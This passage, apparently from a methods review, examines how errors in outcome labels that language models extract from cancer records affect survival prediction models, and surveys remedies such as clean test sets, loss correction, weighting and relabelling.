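To check the labels, the team compared the language model's output with hand annotations of 225 notes. They report a positive predictive value of 79.5% for progression and 86.2% for side effects, and 84% for death or hospice in 50 of the notes. They did not count missed events, so the labels' sensitivity is unknown. They also classed all 225 notes as true or false positives for both progression and side effects. A random sample would normally include many notes that report neither, so the published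 figures may be the share of correct answers rather than positive predictive values. Shahid and colleagues say that later changes to the system greatly improved the results, but give no new figures.

Checking single notes also does little to show whether each patient's outcome and date are right. Only 2.1% of the patients had a recorded death or hospice entry, and the study describes no source for these other than the notes, which often omit deaths.

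The predictors included the number of weeks in the treatment plan and the weekly dose, which was among the most influential. The paper does not specify whether these values were planned or reflect the treatment a patient actually received. Planned values are legitimate predictors, but values from the treatment received partly reveal the outcome, since failure usually means that treatment stopped. The team also presents a calibration curve as evidence that the predicted risks are reliable, but it drew the curve from the same extracted labels. The curve can therefore show only that the predicted risks match the failure rates in those labels, which may themselves be wrong.

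The other study, *Large Language Models are Approximate Survival Estimators* (Zambrano Chaves, Argaw and colleagues, 2026), comes from Microsoft and the Providence hospital network. The researchers turned each patient's data into a short description and had OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol estimate the chance of survival at half-year intervals over ten years. They compared its estimates with those of random survival forests trained on the same data. The two datasets were MSK-CHORD, a public collection of cancer records, and one covering 91,028 Providence patients with five types of cancer.

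GPT-5.6-Sol was often close to the forests in estimating how long patients would live, although it wasn't trained on these datasets. It ranked patients by risk less accurately than the forests in every cancer type. For prostate cancer in MSK-CHORD, its average error was 5.5 years, compared with 6.6 for the forest, but its C-index was 0.75, compared with 0.82.

In the Providence data, a language model extracted the predictors from notes. The study cites earlier papers on the extraction method but reports no chart review for these patients, and it lists extraction errors as a possible source of uncertainty in the predictions. Errors in predictors may harm a model less than errors in outcomes. *The effects of misclassification in routine healthcare databases* found in a case study that substantial errors in the predictors of a stroke risk score did not harm its overall performance. But that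 score adds up only a few simple risk factors, so the finding may not apply to a model that uses dozens of variables.

Survival in the Providence data is measured to death or last contact, but the study does not report where the dates of death came from or how complete they were. GPT-5.6-Sol underestimated survival more at longer intervals. If the records miss deaths, some of this apparent underestimation could be due to errors in the labels, and the forests would have learned from survival times that were too long.

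Another problem is that the genetic predictors could date from up to six months after treatment began. This creates immortal time. Patients had to live long enough to have a mutation recorded, so a recorded mutation may itself be a sign of survival.

In the study's table of results, GPT-5.6-Sol failed the statistical test for calibration in all ten combinations of cancer type and dataset, but the discussion section describes it as well calibrated for colorectal and prostate cancer at Providence. The forests passed the test for all five cancers in MSK-CHORD but only for pancreatic cancer at Providence.

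### The same model trained on two sets of labels

The most direct way to measure how extraction errors affect prediction models would be to train one model on abstracted labels and an identical model on extracted labels, then test both against a careful chart review of other patients. No such experiment appears to have been published in oncology. Benedum and colleagues compared survival analyses based on the two kinds of data, but did not train prediction models on them. Kehl and colleagues tested a model trained on another model's output against human labels, but it classified documents rather than predicting patients' outcomes.

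The closest clinical experiment, *The Label Is Not the Disease* (Jeong, Anand and colleagues, 2026), concerns diabetes, kidney disease and anaemia. It used data from 186,449 volunteers in UK Biobank, a research project that tested everyone's blood at enrolment whether or not a doctor saw a need. No diagnosis or treatment was recorded for 19% of people with results in the diabetes range, 32% of those in the range for kidney disease and 62% of those in the range for anaemia.

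The team trained some models to predict recorded diagnoses and others to predict the blood results, using the same 627 features from participants' earlier records. They then used each model to choose the 10% of undiagnosed people most worth testing. Decision-tree models trained on recorded diagnoses selected 23% to 29% fewer people with abnormal results than those trained on the blood results.

Differences in training data may also explain part of this gap. The team trained the models for recorded diagnoses on everyone, but trained those for blood results only on people without a diagnosis, the group used for testing. A single abnormal result does not establish a disease. Among people whose first result was in the anaemia range and who were still undiagnosed at a repeat visit a few years later, only 26% were still in that range.

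The choice of test labels also mattered. Among the decision-tree models for anaemia, the one that best predicted later diagnoses was the worst at identifying people who had low haemoglobin at enrolment. A team that chose its model by testing on recorded diagnoses would have picked the wrong one. The same could happen in oncology if researchers tested models against progression labels that mainly reflected how often patients had scans.

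The sizes of these effects do not transfer to cancer. Most people with blood test results in the diabetic range have no urgent symptoms to send them to a doctor, while patients on cancer treatment see their doctors often. Labels produced by a language model that reads whole charts also contain different errors from labels based on diagnosis codes.

### Building a clean test set

A clean test set is the most useful remedy, because without one researchers can't tell whether any other remedy has worked. It should be a random sample of the patients for whom doctors would use the model, and researchers must not use it to train or choose between models. *In-Domain Supervised Pathology Report Classification* (2026) describes a suitable procedure for cancer pathology reports. One specialist had originally labelled each report quickly, aiming above all to miss no cases. Two other specialists then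 independently read the full text of a sample of the test reports, and a third settled their disagreements.

This procedure assumes that the reviewers' answers are correct, but ordinary expert labels may not be accurate enough. Holmes and colleagues found that most disagreements between their system and the original labels came from errors in the labels.

The sample also needs to be fairly large. With 400 patients, 120 of whom had the event, the 95% confidence interval for an AUC of 0.80 runs from about 0.75 to 0.85. That margin of 0.05 on each side is roughly the size of the bias in the earlier example, where wrong labels reduced the AUC from 0.80 to 0.74.

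Automated data checks take less work but don't measure how accurate the labels are. Sendak, Sirdeshmukh and colleagues (2022), in *Development and Validation of ML-DQA*, ran 2,999 checks on data for five hospital prediction projects, one of which covered 3,962 people on immunotherapy for cancer. The checks tested for missing values, wrong formats and implausible patterns, such as older patients not dying more often than younger ones, so labels that missed a fifth of all progressions could still pass every check.

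Researchers who can't review enough patients to measure the AUC directly can review a smaller sample to estimate error rates, then use those rates to correct the AUC. Zawistowski and colleagues did this for the veterans' model with 5,000 randomly chosen patients. Over 20 repetitions with different samples, the corrected AUC averaged 0.658, close to the true 0.669, but ranged from 0.626 to 0.692. Only two of the 20 confidence intervals contained the true value, because the method did not account for uncertainty in the estimated error rates.

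### Correcting the training

Training adjusts a model to minimise its loss, a penalty for predictions that do not match the labels. Loss correction accounts for label errors when calculating this penalty. The model estimates the true risk of an event, and the training program converts that estimate into the probability that the label records an event before comparing it with the label. If the labels have a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95%, an estimate of 60% becomes 50%. Events missing from the labels therefore do not push the model's estimates of true risk down.

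The correction depends on accurate error rates. If researchers assumed a sensitivity of 90% in this example, the model would learn a risk of 53% instead of 60%. They can let the error rates vary between patients, but estimating that variation takes a larger validation sample.

Symmetric losses can be used without knowing the error rates. With these losses, the penalties for a "yes" label and a "no" label add up to the same constant for every prediction. When Charoenphakdee and colleagues applied such a loss to pairs of patients, random label errors rescaled the total penalty and added a constant to it, but did not change which model had the lowest penalty, so the best ranking on labels with errors was also the best on correct labels.

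This works only if errors are unrelated to patients' characteristics within each true class. A database that misses more deaths in one region than in another would not meet this condition. Symmetric losses also can't recover probabilities, so the model can rank patients by risk but can't estimate that a patient's risk is, for example, 60%.

A simpler approach is to train on the imperfect labels and then use a validation sample to convert the model's scores into correct risks. This also relies on the model ranking patients' risks correctly, but it needs fewer reviewed charts than training a new model. Researchers would have to check calibration separately in each group where the error rates might differ.

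Weighting can help when some events are missing but the recorded ones are real. In a group of 1,000 patients with 600 deaths and a capture rate of 85%, the data contain 510 deaths. Weighting each recorded death by 1/0.85 restores the total to 600, and the 490 patients without a recorded death must then be weighted down to count as 400. With separate weights for each group, the model would learn a risk of 60% in both groups. The method assumes that researchers know the capture rate for each kind of patient, and that the recorded deaths among each kind are typical of the missing ones.

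Many methods for such data assume that every event has the same chance of being recorded. Jeong and colleagues could test this assumption because they had blood results for everyone, and they found that it did not hold. Among people whose results were in the diabetes range, earlier records predicted, with an AUC of 0.88, who had a diagnosis.

### Relabelling and uncertain labels

Researchers can also try to repair the labels, for example by running a second labelling method and reviewing the cases where the two disagree. *Large Language Model-Assisted Cleaning of Report-Derived Labels* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to relabel 24,434 reports in a public collection of chest CT scans. The new labels matched the existing ones in 96.4% of 439,812 comparisons. Radiologists reviewed 97 of the disagreements and judged GPT-5.4's label correct in 72.

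If those 97 cases were typical, using GPT-5.4's answer in all of the roughly 15,800 disagreements would correct about 11,700 labels and introduce about 4,100 new errors. That would be a clear improvement, but having people settle the disagreements would be better where time allows. Neither approach would find labels that both methods got wrong.

Relabelling becomes circular if researchers review only the patients whose recorded outcomes differ sharply from the model's predictions. Like adjudicating only disagreements, this can raise the model's score but not lower it, so it may be acceptable for training data but not for a test set.

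Researchers can give the model a probability instead of deciding each doubtful case. Using the predictive values from the earlier example gives the right overall average but makes high risks less accurate. Every recorded progression would be treated as 87% likely to be real, and every patient without one as having an 8% chance of progression. A group with a true risk of 60% would then get an average label of 48%, lower than the 50% in the raw labels.

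The probability that a patient's cancer progressed depends on her true risk as well as on her label. If her true risk is 60%, a recorded progression is 96% likely to be real, and if none is recorded, there is still a 24% chance that she progressed. If her true risk is 10%, those figures are 64% and 2%. Researchers don't know the true risks in advance, so they use a procedure called expectation-maximization. They start with rough estimates of the risks, calculate these probabilities, refit the model to them, and repeat until the results stop changing much.

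*From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* applies a version of this approach to untested patients who are labeled negative. The sepsis experiment used records of 5,301 intensive care patients and simulated which of them doctors would test, so the researchers could compare the results with the original labels. With real data, the approach depends on a correct model of who gets tested and why.

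Some methods go further and estimate how both false-positive and false-negative rates vary between patients, without using any validated patients. *Statistical inference for association studies in the presence of binary outcome misclassification* presents one. These methods need stronger assumptions about how the outcome and the errors depend on patients' characteristics, and ordinary test data can't confirm those assumptions.

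For survival models, the date of an event is often harder to establish than whether it happened. *Risk Prediction with Imperfect Survival Outcome Information from Electronic Health Records* (2021) presents a method in which reviewers read the charts of a random sample of patients and record only whether each had the event by the end of follow-up. The method fits an initial survival model to these labels, then refines it with error-prone event dates for the whole cohort. For progression, these dates could come from the first code for metastasis or the first note that a language model flags. The method allows for many kinds of dating error, but it requires the reviewers to identify correctly who progressed.
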